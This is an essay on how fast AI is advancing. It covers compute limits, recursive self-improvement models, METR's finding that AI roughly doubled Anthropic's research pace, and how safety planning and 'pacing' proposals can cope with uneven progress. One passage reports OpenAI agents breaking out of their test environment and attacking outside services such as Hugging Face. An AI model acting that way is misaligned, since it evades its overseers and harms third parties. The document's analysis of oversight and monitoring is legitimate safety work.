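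Physical limits point to a similar date. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, about as much as nine large nuclear reactors produce. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, expects the tightest limit by 2030 to be the output of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. Epoch AI judged that the industry could probably overcome each of the possible bottlenecks it examined up to 2030. These views are compatible, because growth that is barely feasible in 2030 can't continue at the same rate for several more years.

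When spending stops growing, computing power will still grow as chips improve. If each dollar buys about 35% more computing every year, the formula from Whitfill and colleagues gives a time horizon that doubles about every two and a half years, instead of every few months. On a chart of only a year or two, this would look much like a plateau. AI that does its own research is the main reason to expect faster progress than this.

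### The sell-off of late 2026

AI companies' spending was already outgrowing their income before share prices fell. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that point, further growth in spending depends on savings, loans or new investors, which makes it more sensitive to financial markets. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues note in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that recessions and a stock market crash interrupted the railway, electrification and dot-com booms, and companies that had overspent went out of business.

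The Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Investors worried about the returns on AI spending and about how companies would finance it.

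But demand for computing hadn't fallen. On 17 November Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for its next quarter, and said customers who renewed long-term rentals of its older Hopper chips were paying up to twice their original rate. Chips can be scarce while share prices fall, because those prices depend on profits that investors expect years from now.

The sell-off could still slow AI, but with a delay. Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned about $600 billion of capital spending for 2026, and much of it pays for data centres that will open in later years. Chips that companies have already ordered will keep arriving after investors lose interest. The labs are more exposed. Anthropic raised $30 billion in early 2026, which would cover only nine months of computing at its third-quarter rate, or about six months if its spending kept quadrupling each year. Revenue covers part of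 the bill, but a lab that grows this fast needs new money often and may have to raise it in a weak market.

### What release dates hide

Most charts of AI progress place a model at its release date, which can be months after the developer finished training it. If that delay is always the same, the curve shifts to the right but keeps its slope. If the delay changes, so does the visible pace. Suppose the best model in the labs gains a steady 14 points a year on Epoch's index. If labs hold models for two months at the start of a year and eight months at the end, the public sees only six months of progress that year, or 7 points. If the delay then shrinks back to two months over the next year, the public sees 18 months of progress, or 21 points.

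OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index in September, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The next Astra release was GPT-6.2 in November, so the public saw one larger step where it might have seen two smaller ones.

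Google's releases that autumn made progress look faster instead. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* by the testing company Artificial Analysis. But Neon ranked third overall, below models that were already out. Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place three weeks earlier, while Google was offering it only to selected users. Neon therefore added to the count of releases without raising the best score. Models released so close together probably share much of the same research, so the quick releases don't mean that Google's researchers had sped up.

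Charts of public models missed much of Anthropic's speed-up because they left out its internal models. METR's investigation of Anthropic covered three internal models whose training ended between July and October 2026. All three were better than any public model, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

Holding a model back can also affect the true pace, though less directly. The lab's own researchers can keep using the model, so their work needn't slow down. But the lab loses revenue that would have helped pay for its next chips, and rivals can't study the model or copy what works, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI showed o1. Fixing a model that failed its safety tests also takes staff and computing that could have gone into the next one. These effects slow the field somewhat, and they slow followers more than the leader.

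Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that staff at the two labs are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the labs did so, public charts would show a plateau even if research had not slowed. Outsiders could tell whether it had slowed only if the labs gave them the kind of access that Anthropic gave METR.

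## Does AI that does AI research make the curve steeper?

AI could speed up its own improvement, because better AI can do more of the research that produces better AI. The leading labs have begun to use their models this way. But this feedback loop fades if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the supply of AI researchers. The outcome depends mainly on r, the returns to research, which is the number of times AI software's efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

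### When the loop runs away

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the loop with a toy model in their 2025 paper for Forethought. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples each time, while the workforce only doubles.

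Now suppose the second doubling takes three papers instead of six, and each later doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the one before. Improvements still get harder to find, but two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. No real system could do that, but progress would be extremely fast until something stopped it.

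In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous one, but twice as many AI researchers do it. It therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, and with r = 0.8 it takes about 19% more. The next table assumes the first doubling takes 30 days. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient.

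| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 days | 60 days | 143 days | 2 years |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 30 days | 19 days | 11 days | 6 months |
| 3 | 30 days | 5 days | 11 hours | under 3 months |

Even a fading loop can be fast at first. With r = 0.8, efficiency rises 64-fold in the first year, so people might not be able to tell at the time that the loop was fading.

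The calculation assumes that AI does all the research, r stays the same, and twice as many AI researchers do the work twice as fast. The last assumption affects the speed but not the threshold. If λ in the Jones model is 0.5, because the researchers duplicate each other's work, the loop still accelerates whenever r is above 1, but with r = 1.2 each doubling takes only 6% less time than the one before. The calculation also assumes that researchers never have to wait for computing power, which is the most doubtful assumption.

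### How acceleration becomes an S-curve

The returns to research can't stay high forever, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. At that limit, further research wouldn't help, so r would be zero.

Suppose r starts at 1.5 and falls by 0.1 with every doubling.

| Doubling | r just before it | Length | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | – | 30 days | 1 month |
| 4th | 1.3 | 17 days | 3 months |
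| 7th | 1.0 | 14 days | 4 months |
| 10th | 0.7 | 24 days | 6 months |
| 12th | 0.5 | 76 days | 10 months |
| 13th | 0.4 | 7 months | 17 months |
| 14th | 0.3 | 3 years | 4 years |

The fifteenth doubling would take almost 50 years. On a logarithmic axis, this is an S-curve that is steepest when r passes 1. On an ordinary axis, the fastest growth comes later, at about the eleventh and twelfth doublings, because each doubling adds twice as much as the one before. The loop makes the curve much steeper but doesn't remove its ceiling.

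How far AI would get before levelling off depends on how quickly r falls, which nobody knows. Eth and Davidson see no reason for the limit to be just above human ability, since people were only the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science. The first AI that can do all AI research will also probably take far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

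### What is r for AI software?

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
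| Reinforcement learning, amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant. The 90% interval for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so each doubling could take anywhere from 19% longer than the last to a third less time. The figure for algorithms in general is much cruder. It is a typical improvement of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computing degrees.

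Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures upwards. The gains from better training methods multiply with those from other improvements, such as fine-tuning and software tools that help a model use what it knows, and including these might raise r by up to a factor of two. The efficiency figures also leave out new abilities, and counting those might raise r by another factor of two. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4, but they lower this to between 0.5 and 2 when they allow for a fixed supply of chips.

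With an r of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and with an r of 2, each takes 30% less time. The adjustments are educated guesses, and any one of them is large enough to move r across the threshold. So the paper makes a runaway loop plausible but doesn't show that one is likely.

### If the chips stay the same

All the estimates of r come from years when computing power was growing quickly. More chips let researchers run more experiments, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates came from hardware. Growing computing power also let people try ideas at new scales, where easy improvements remained. The work by Gundlach and colleagues on the transformer supports this objection, because most of the efficiency gain they reconstructed appears only as training runs get bigger. A loop running on fixed chips would not get these gains.

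Eth and Davidson answer that better software reduces the computing each experiment needs. If a model that once needed a data centre can train on a laptop, a lab can run many more experiments on the same chips. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. AI systems doing research could catch bugs before a run starts, stop the run once the result is clear, and analyse every result in more depth than people have time for.

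This answer works only if small experiments remain informative. If researchers have to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, and the lab uses each efficiency gain to train a more capable model at the same cost, the number of useful experiments it can run stays the same however many AI researchers it has. Whitfill and Wu's data from four labs could not show whether extra labour can make up for scarce computing.

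Training time could slow the loop as well. A large model takes months to train, and it can't do research until training ends. Eth and Davidson think labs could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a training run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. They expect training time to delay a runaway loop rather than prevent it.

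Toby Ord gives this delay a larger role in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Growth can approach infinity by a particular date only if the time for one trip around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but always finite. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first is twice as efficient as its predecessor, the second four times, the third eight times, and so on. Efficiency would rise about a thousandfold in the first year and 69-billion-fold over two years. Ord's result therefore weakens the case for an infinite explosion more than the case for dangerously fast progress.

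### An easy middle?

AI's contribution to its own improvement may also follow an S-curve. Early models are too weak to help much. Later models can fix bugs in training code, clean data, write practice tasks and run experiments, and each of these jobs goes from barely possible to routine over a few generations. If many jobs make that transition at once, each improvement in AI produces a larger improvement in its successor, and the process sustains itself. Near the top of the curve, AI already does these jobs well, and further improvements become hard to find.

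Small versions of the loop already exist. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an AI agent to tune the training of a small language model for about two days. It found about twenty changes that also worked on a larger version. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. One round of tuning can't show whether the loop would sustain itself, because the next twenty changes might save much less.

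This model predicts an easy middle, the opposite of the hard-middle hypothesis. The two can be partly reconciled if people find AI research harder and harder until AI can do most of it, after which progress might become easy. But that would require a slow period before AI takes over the research. If models become useful soon enough, their help offsets the rising difficulty and the slow period never comes. There has been no long plateau since 2023, which fits an early contribution from AI better than a late one.

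The models do conflict over returns, r. In the stronger version of the hard-middle hypothesis, r falls in the middle, whereas self-sustaining progress there requires r to be above 1. It also requires AI to help with the jobs that limit progress. For example, a lab short of good research ideas would gain little from fixing bugs faster.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was accelerating the company's research, according to METR's summary (available in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). METR published its assessment on 5 November.

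Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its training methods had become, records crediting progress to particular staff, and data on headcount, computing power and spending on AI agents. METR's staff also read internal surveys and interviewed about fifteen people. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of this material. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

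METR's figure of a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 comes from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index. From all its evidence, METR estimated a factor of about two for well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez's *AI is now building AI twice as fast*. If Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra unit, or 40% of all current progress. At the low end of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast, the same 80% comes to 18% of current progress.

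METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them rather than doing research alone, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. By Anthropic's own figures, the share of the company's research work that Claude did from start to finish, with people supervising, rose from almost none early in 2026 to about a quarter by August.

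METR looked for limits on algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments, and found none likely to block further progress in the next twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. The finding also covers only a year, so a loop could speed up throughout 2027 and still flatten in 2028.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, the company said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers and said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic later said in a filing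 for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expected from its next models.

### How solid is the doubling?

METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, with different benchmarks, and without particular models. Almost every version gave a roughly twofold speed-up. These checks test whether the result could come from chance or from choices in the analysis, but they can't show whether the old growth rate is a fair comparison or what caused the new one.

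Toby Ord thinks the scores show one large jump plus a smaller speed-up. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for this, he finds that progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before.

Anthropic's published scores support Ord's reading. Before Mythos Preview, its best models were gaining about 13.6 points a year. At 1.9 times that rate, they would gain about 12 more points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend. If that whole jump was a one-off gain, about 6 of the 12 extra points remain, which makes progress roughly 1.5 times as fast as before. Opus 4.7, a less capable model released after Mythos Preview, scored close to the old trend. But treating the whole jump as a one-off assumes that AI's help with research did not contribute to it.

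Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were the main evidence Anthropic let METR publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a fair reply to Ord, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its staff disagreed about how to combine it.

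Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was helping.

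Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow. Its speed-up looks smaller when compared with rival companies' models, which could mean that it was partly catching up or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result when he tried to check it with public data, but he came away convinced. His check makes a statistical accident less likely, but it doesn't settle why the slope changed.

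The timing is weaker evidence than it first appears. The acceleration began in October 2025, when Claude was becoming able to write code alone for hours, and Rodriguez treats this as evidence that AI caused it. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, with AI becoming the main cause later. Progress can also speed up without a feedback loop. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models, and that speedup came with a new training method and more thinking time, before AI could do much research.

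METR's measurements mostly cover tasks that a program can grade, so messier work may not have sped up as much. But the index can also miss progress. METR points out that mathematics scores didn't rise much faster even as AI solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic staff report much larger gains than METR measured. Those with access to the company's most capable internal model said, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Todd recounts that the median researcher had reported a twofold gain from Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and that the average for Mythos Preview that spring was fourfold. He distrusts the size of these figures because an earlier METR study found that software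 engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

Such a number is easy to misjudge. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain across all work would mean Anthropic could do equally well without any AI if its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. In April, Redwood Research thought a gain that large was very unlikely. Someone who finishes four times as many coding tasks may still spend just as long deciding which experiment to run.

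Output figures raise a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that under several standard economic models, an eightfold increase in code would still make each researcher more than twice as productive overall. If research output rises with the square root of the amount of code, for instance, eight times as much code gives 2.8 times the output. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which Anthropic's warning puts in doubt. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

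A 12-fold gain in productivity, if real, could still produce only METR's twofold gain in speed, because research also needs computing power. More productive people may just wait longer for the same chips. If the whole doubling came from a 12-fold increase in effective labour, the pace of progress would be proportional to labour raised to the power of about 0.28. Doubling the pace again would then require staff to become another 12 times as productive.

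If staff are exaggerating and the true gain is only fourfold, the power is 0.5, and another fourfold gain would double the pace again. If METR's doubling is right, then, each real gain in productivity speeds up progress more than it would if the survey figures were accurate, so doubts about the surveys alone aren't a reason to expect a weak loop.

### Naam's weaker loop

Naam estimated in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly, and eventually to improve itself without human help, but with diminishing returns unless someone makes a major conceptual breakthrough.

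The loop could be weak even without a low r if doubling the efficiency of AI software raised research effort by much less than 100%, because agents still need supervision or have to wait for chips. With r = 1, the loop would be five to ten times too weak if each doubling of efficiency raised effective research effort by only 7% to 15%. Eth and Davidson assume an increase of 100% in their calculation.

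Naam bases much of his scepticism on how agents perform at OpenAI. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded without help 86% of the time. If failures were independent and an agent couldn't recover from them, it would complete ten such tasks in a row only about 22% of the time. Autonomous research would require much longer chains of tasks. Naam wrote before METR published its findings on Anthropic, but their accounts of the present are more alike than their headlines suggest. Naam distinguishes AI that makes human researchers more productive from AI that improves itself alone. METR found mainly the first kind at Anthropic, and it can speed up research a great deal even when a person has to check the work every 15 minutes.

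Naam and Rodriguez seem to differ on how much research AI already does by itself. Naam reads a chart from Anthropic as showing that Claude works with staff on, or leads, more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously. Rodriguez's figure of about a quarter done from start to finish includes work that people supervised, so both can be true. The strength of the loop depends on how much time that supervision takes. Research is nearly autonomous in practice if a researcher spends five minutes checking a day's work by an agent, but not if the checking takes half a day.

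A second factual dispute is about diminishing returns. Naam thinks they are strong, whereas METR saw no strong ones at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted the part of METR's report that contains the evidence that could settle this. Naam's figures come from OpenAI, and returns might really differ between the two companies.

The remaining disagreement is about assumptions. Naam assumes today's weak links will persist in a future loop that runs without people. METR sees a significant risk that better models will bring even faster acceleration, because each generation can take over jobs the previous one could not do. Mowshowitz goes further, saying a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. These extrapolations assume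 the last jobs will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, but choosing research directions may be much harder to automate than running experiments.

METR's doubling doesn't show that r is above 1 either. When AI starts to do research that people used to do, research effort jumps and progress speeds up, whatever the value of r. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a leading model could soon run millions of copies of it. If AI could do all AI research, this extra labour might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from six months to one or two. Progress would then keep accelerating if r were above 1 and slow down if r were below 1, but early on both paths would look like what METR saw.

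The paths should diverge as AI takes over more of the work. If AI goes from doing a quarter of Anthropic's research to nearly all of it and the company's models still improve only about twice as fast as before October 2025, Naam's weak loop will look right. If the speed-up instead grows to four or eight times while computing power expands at its usual rate, he is probably wrong. METR already saw hints that some growth rates had risen further by the autumn, but so much of the evidence is hidden that outsiders can't tell by how much.

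## How should plans allow for an uneven pace?

AI keeps improving while companies build safeguards. Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop a reliable system for monitoring AI agents, and the agents' time horizon is 27 hours when it starts. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, as METR first estimated, it will reach about 90 hours by the time the system is ready. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the pace that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November 2026, it will reach about 270 hours. A team that planned for the slower pace would finish on time, but its system would be designed for much weaker agents than the ones it has to monitor.

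### When most of the gain comes in two months

Even the right yearly rate can mislead. Suppose the time horizon grows tenfold over the year, with a 6.3-fold gain in two months and only a 1.6-fold gain over the other ten. Suppose also that the company's existing monitoring stops working once agents reach five times today's time horizon.

| Growth over the year | Old monitoring fails after | Time without working monitoring | Notice, if the company waits for the time horizon to double |
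|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold, steady | 16 months | none | 9 months |
| 10-fold, steady | 8.4 months | 3.6 months | 4.8 months |
| 10-fold, mostly in the first two months | 1.7 months | 10.3 months | 1 month |
| 10-fold, mostly in the last two months | 11.2 months | 0.8 months | 1 month |

The period without working monitoring could last less than one month or more than ten, depending on when the burst came. A planner who knew the tenfold figure but assumed steady growth would expect three and a half months.

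Waiting for a warning sign doesn't help much either. The project takes twelve months, but if the company starts when the time horizon doubles, it has nearly five months left at a steady pace and only one in a burst. With steady growth of tenfold a year, it would have to start when agents reached a tenth of the dangerous level. With bursts, even that could be too late, because one burst might come at the end of a year and the next at the start of the following year, and a 12-month period that included both would bring 57-fold growth.

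The example in the table is extreme, but perhaps not by much. Its burst amounts to 9.6 months of average progress in two months. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Claude Mythos Preview as a burst of the size in its title. On Anthropic's own index, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the earlier trend. It came two months after Opus 4.6, so the index implies about seven months of progress in two.

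Extrapolating from a burst is a worse mistake than ignoring it. The same essay calculated that if the time horizon kept doubling every month, which it considered unlikely, AI would complete tasks of more than 11,000 hours (over five years of full-time work) by the end of 2026. The best public models reached 27 hours in November.

### What a lull does to preparation

Slow stretches can be dangerous too. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (2024), the policy analyst Anton Leicht argued that a plateau would leave governments less prepared just as the risks were building. With few new dangers in the news, politicians would lose interest in regulation, while companies would press them to remove rules that might be holding back growth. Earlier warnings would also look false, so officials would distrust the proposals based on them and the people who had made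 them, even when those people proposed something new.

Meanwhile, chips would get cheaper, and energy supplies and the number of trained researchers would keep growing. A new method or renewed investment could put these built-up resources to use all at once. Leicht asks readers to imagine that developers had invented today's language models when computing was 100 times cheaper. Developers would have scaled the models up much faster, leaving governments less time to respond.

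Leicht describes a second overhang, in the use of AI. Early chatbots had serious flaws that did little damage because hardly anyone depended on them. After a plateau, companies could put a new kind of AI straight into products that millions of people already use. The new AI might also fail in new ways, so safeguards designed for earlier AI might not work.

The size of the overhang depends on what caused the lull. If a dollar buys 35% more computing each year, Leicht's hundredfold improvement takes 15 years, and a two-year lull brings only a 1.8-fold improvement. But if companies keep buying chips throughout the lull, and total computing power keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, two years bring a sixfold increase. A burst is therefore more likely to follow a lull in ideas, if investors stay patient, than a lull in funding. Leicht expected the supply of chips to keep growing through an AI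 slump because so many industries use them. That reason is weaker now that most of what Nvidia sells goes to AI data centres.

The talk of a slowdown in 2025 suggests that people can become complacent without any lull in progress if the latest model disappoints them. That August, Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* called GPT-5 "uneventful", and by the end of the year forecasters expected AGI later than they had at the start. But measured progress hadn't plateaued, and Epoch AI's index was still rising at the faster pace that began in 2024.

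The closest thing to Leicht's overhang was the long plateau in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which ended with a steep improvement in 2026. OpenAI attributes the improvement mostly to earlier research and investment in computing, which is roughly how an overhang should work. But reasoning models kept improving during the plateau, so governments never had the quiet period that Leicht worried about.

The warnings quickly regained credibility, at least inside the industry, where more than 1,300 employees signed a public letter about the pace of AI in July 2026. Governments were less convinced. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September, President Trump rejected the idea on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This happened in the middle of the mathematical wave, so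 politicians evidently may resist a slowdown even when progress hasn't plateaued.

Leicht's advice holds up better than the sequence of events he predicted. He wanted people who warn about AI to say openly that progress might stall. He also wanted governments to hire experts and give them the access and tools to follow the field, instead of writing narrow rules for today's systems. Neither recommendation depends on knowing when progress will next slow down or speed up.

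### Dates, triggers and scenarios

Planners can tie actions to dates, to what AI can do, or to how fast it is improving. They can also consider several possible futures and look for steps that work in all of them.

| Way of planning | In a burst | In a lull |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | The date may come too late | Preparation continues |
| Capability triggers | The rule applies, but with little notice | Nothing forces anyone to prepare |
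| Speed triggers | The rule applies after months of data | The rule may lapse while an overhang builds |
| Scenarios | They show what must be ready beforehand | They show what would be wasted |

The White House uses fixed dates. Six AI companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Fixed dates suit this kind of work because a company needs auditors whatever its next model can do, and they keep people working when progress slows. They suit limits on particular models less well, because a yearly review could fall ten months after a burst of progress.

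A capability trigger avoids that problem because it takes effect whenever AI reaches a given level, but someone has to notice that AI has reached it. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that people could have argued about whether a rule that applied at 20 hours covered the model. A trigger also works only for abilities that someone thought to test. A government surprised by a jump in capability may have to use whatever powers it already has. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026).

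Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to risk, includes a threshold that is triggered when two years of AI progress happen in one. That pace directly affects lead times, because during the 12 months it takes to build a safeguard, AI would advance as much as it used to in 24 months.

It is hard to measure the pace of progress in time to act on it. Epoch's score for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, is 154, with an interval almost 7 points wide. If the index's trend doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, it would take six months to rise 7 points above the old trend. Scores from several models give a more precise estimate than one score, but a two-month burst of faster progress could easily end before anyone was sure it had started.

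The answer also depends on which models count. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that estimates of Anthropic's speed-up rose over a few weeks, from at least 1.5-fold in one of the company's model reports to 1.7 in another, and then to 1.9 once METR included newer internal models. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold, and the company later agreed. This is less clear if only the speed-up caused by AI counts, because METR's best guess for that part is 1.7.

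Nobody can predict the pace of AI progress, so planners can prepare for several scenarios. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) describes futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a group of experts, also treats both a slowdown and an acceleration as plausible. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival of superintelligence would allow, or if it assumes 2027 and has no fallback for a later date.

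A government could publish four scenarios and then carry on as before, though, because scenarios don't include a trigger for acting. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggests that people with different views of the future name in advance the signs that would favour each view, then collect the data. He and Cotra agreed that one such sign is how well training on games, code and simulations carries over to messy work such as booking travel. If it carries over well, the need for real-world experience will limit the pace less than Narayanan expects.

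A sensible plan would probably set dates for slow, useful work such as training inspectors, and use triggers for restrictions on particular models. The triggers would need wide safety margins, and some would fire too early, because the lead time is 12 months and growth can happen in two months.

### Proposals to slow the frontier

A plan could also try to make the pace less uneven. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. Supporters of pacing mainly want to keep research by AI from moving faster than people can supervise it.

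*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that brought the idea to wide attention, appeared on 28 July 2026. Willison reports 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter says society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

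They wanted government help because a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. One later example is OpenAI, which in September paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, without knowing whether other labs were following similar standards.

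Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the letter and called for slower progress now. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was that in July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could not learn much about controlling strong models from the weak ones of the time. They can learn much from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

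In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. With a 90-day wait, a developer could start using a much more capable model for this research at most about four times a year, however quickly each model worked. The rule suits bursts of progress because it slows development more when new models arrive faster.

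Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from building capabilities to safety and related work. Smaller research projects are continuing.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, modelled how much time these measures would gain. The table gives the median estimates from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

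| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

The six-week delay to pretraining would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects his model slightly underestimates the effect. Researchers can keep finding better methods for the training run while it waits. The estimates are very uncertain and depend on his model of self-improvement, but they suggest that the length of a delay is a poor guide to how long it postpones dangerous capabilities. Lifland wants a pause on AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement, because he doubts that a year or two is long enough to learn how to make superintelligence safe.

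### A speed limit in units of perplexity

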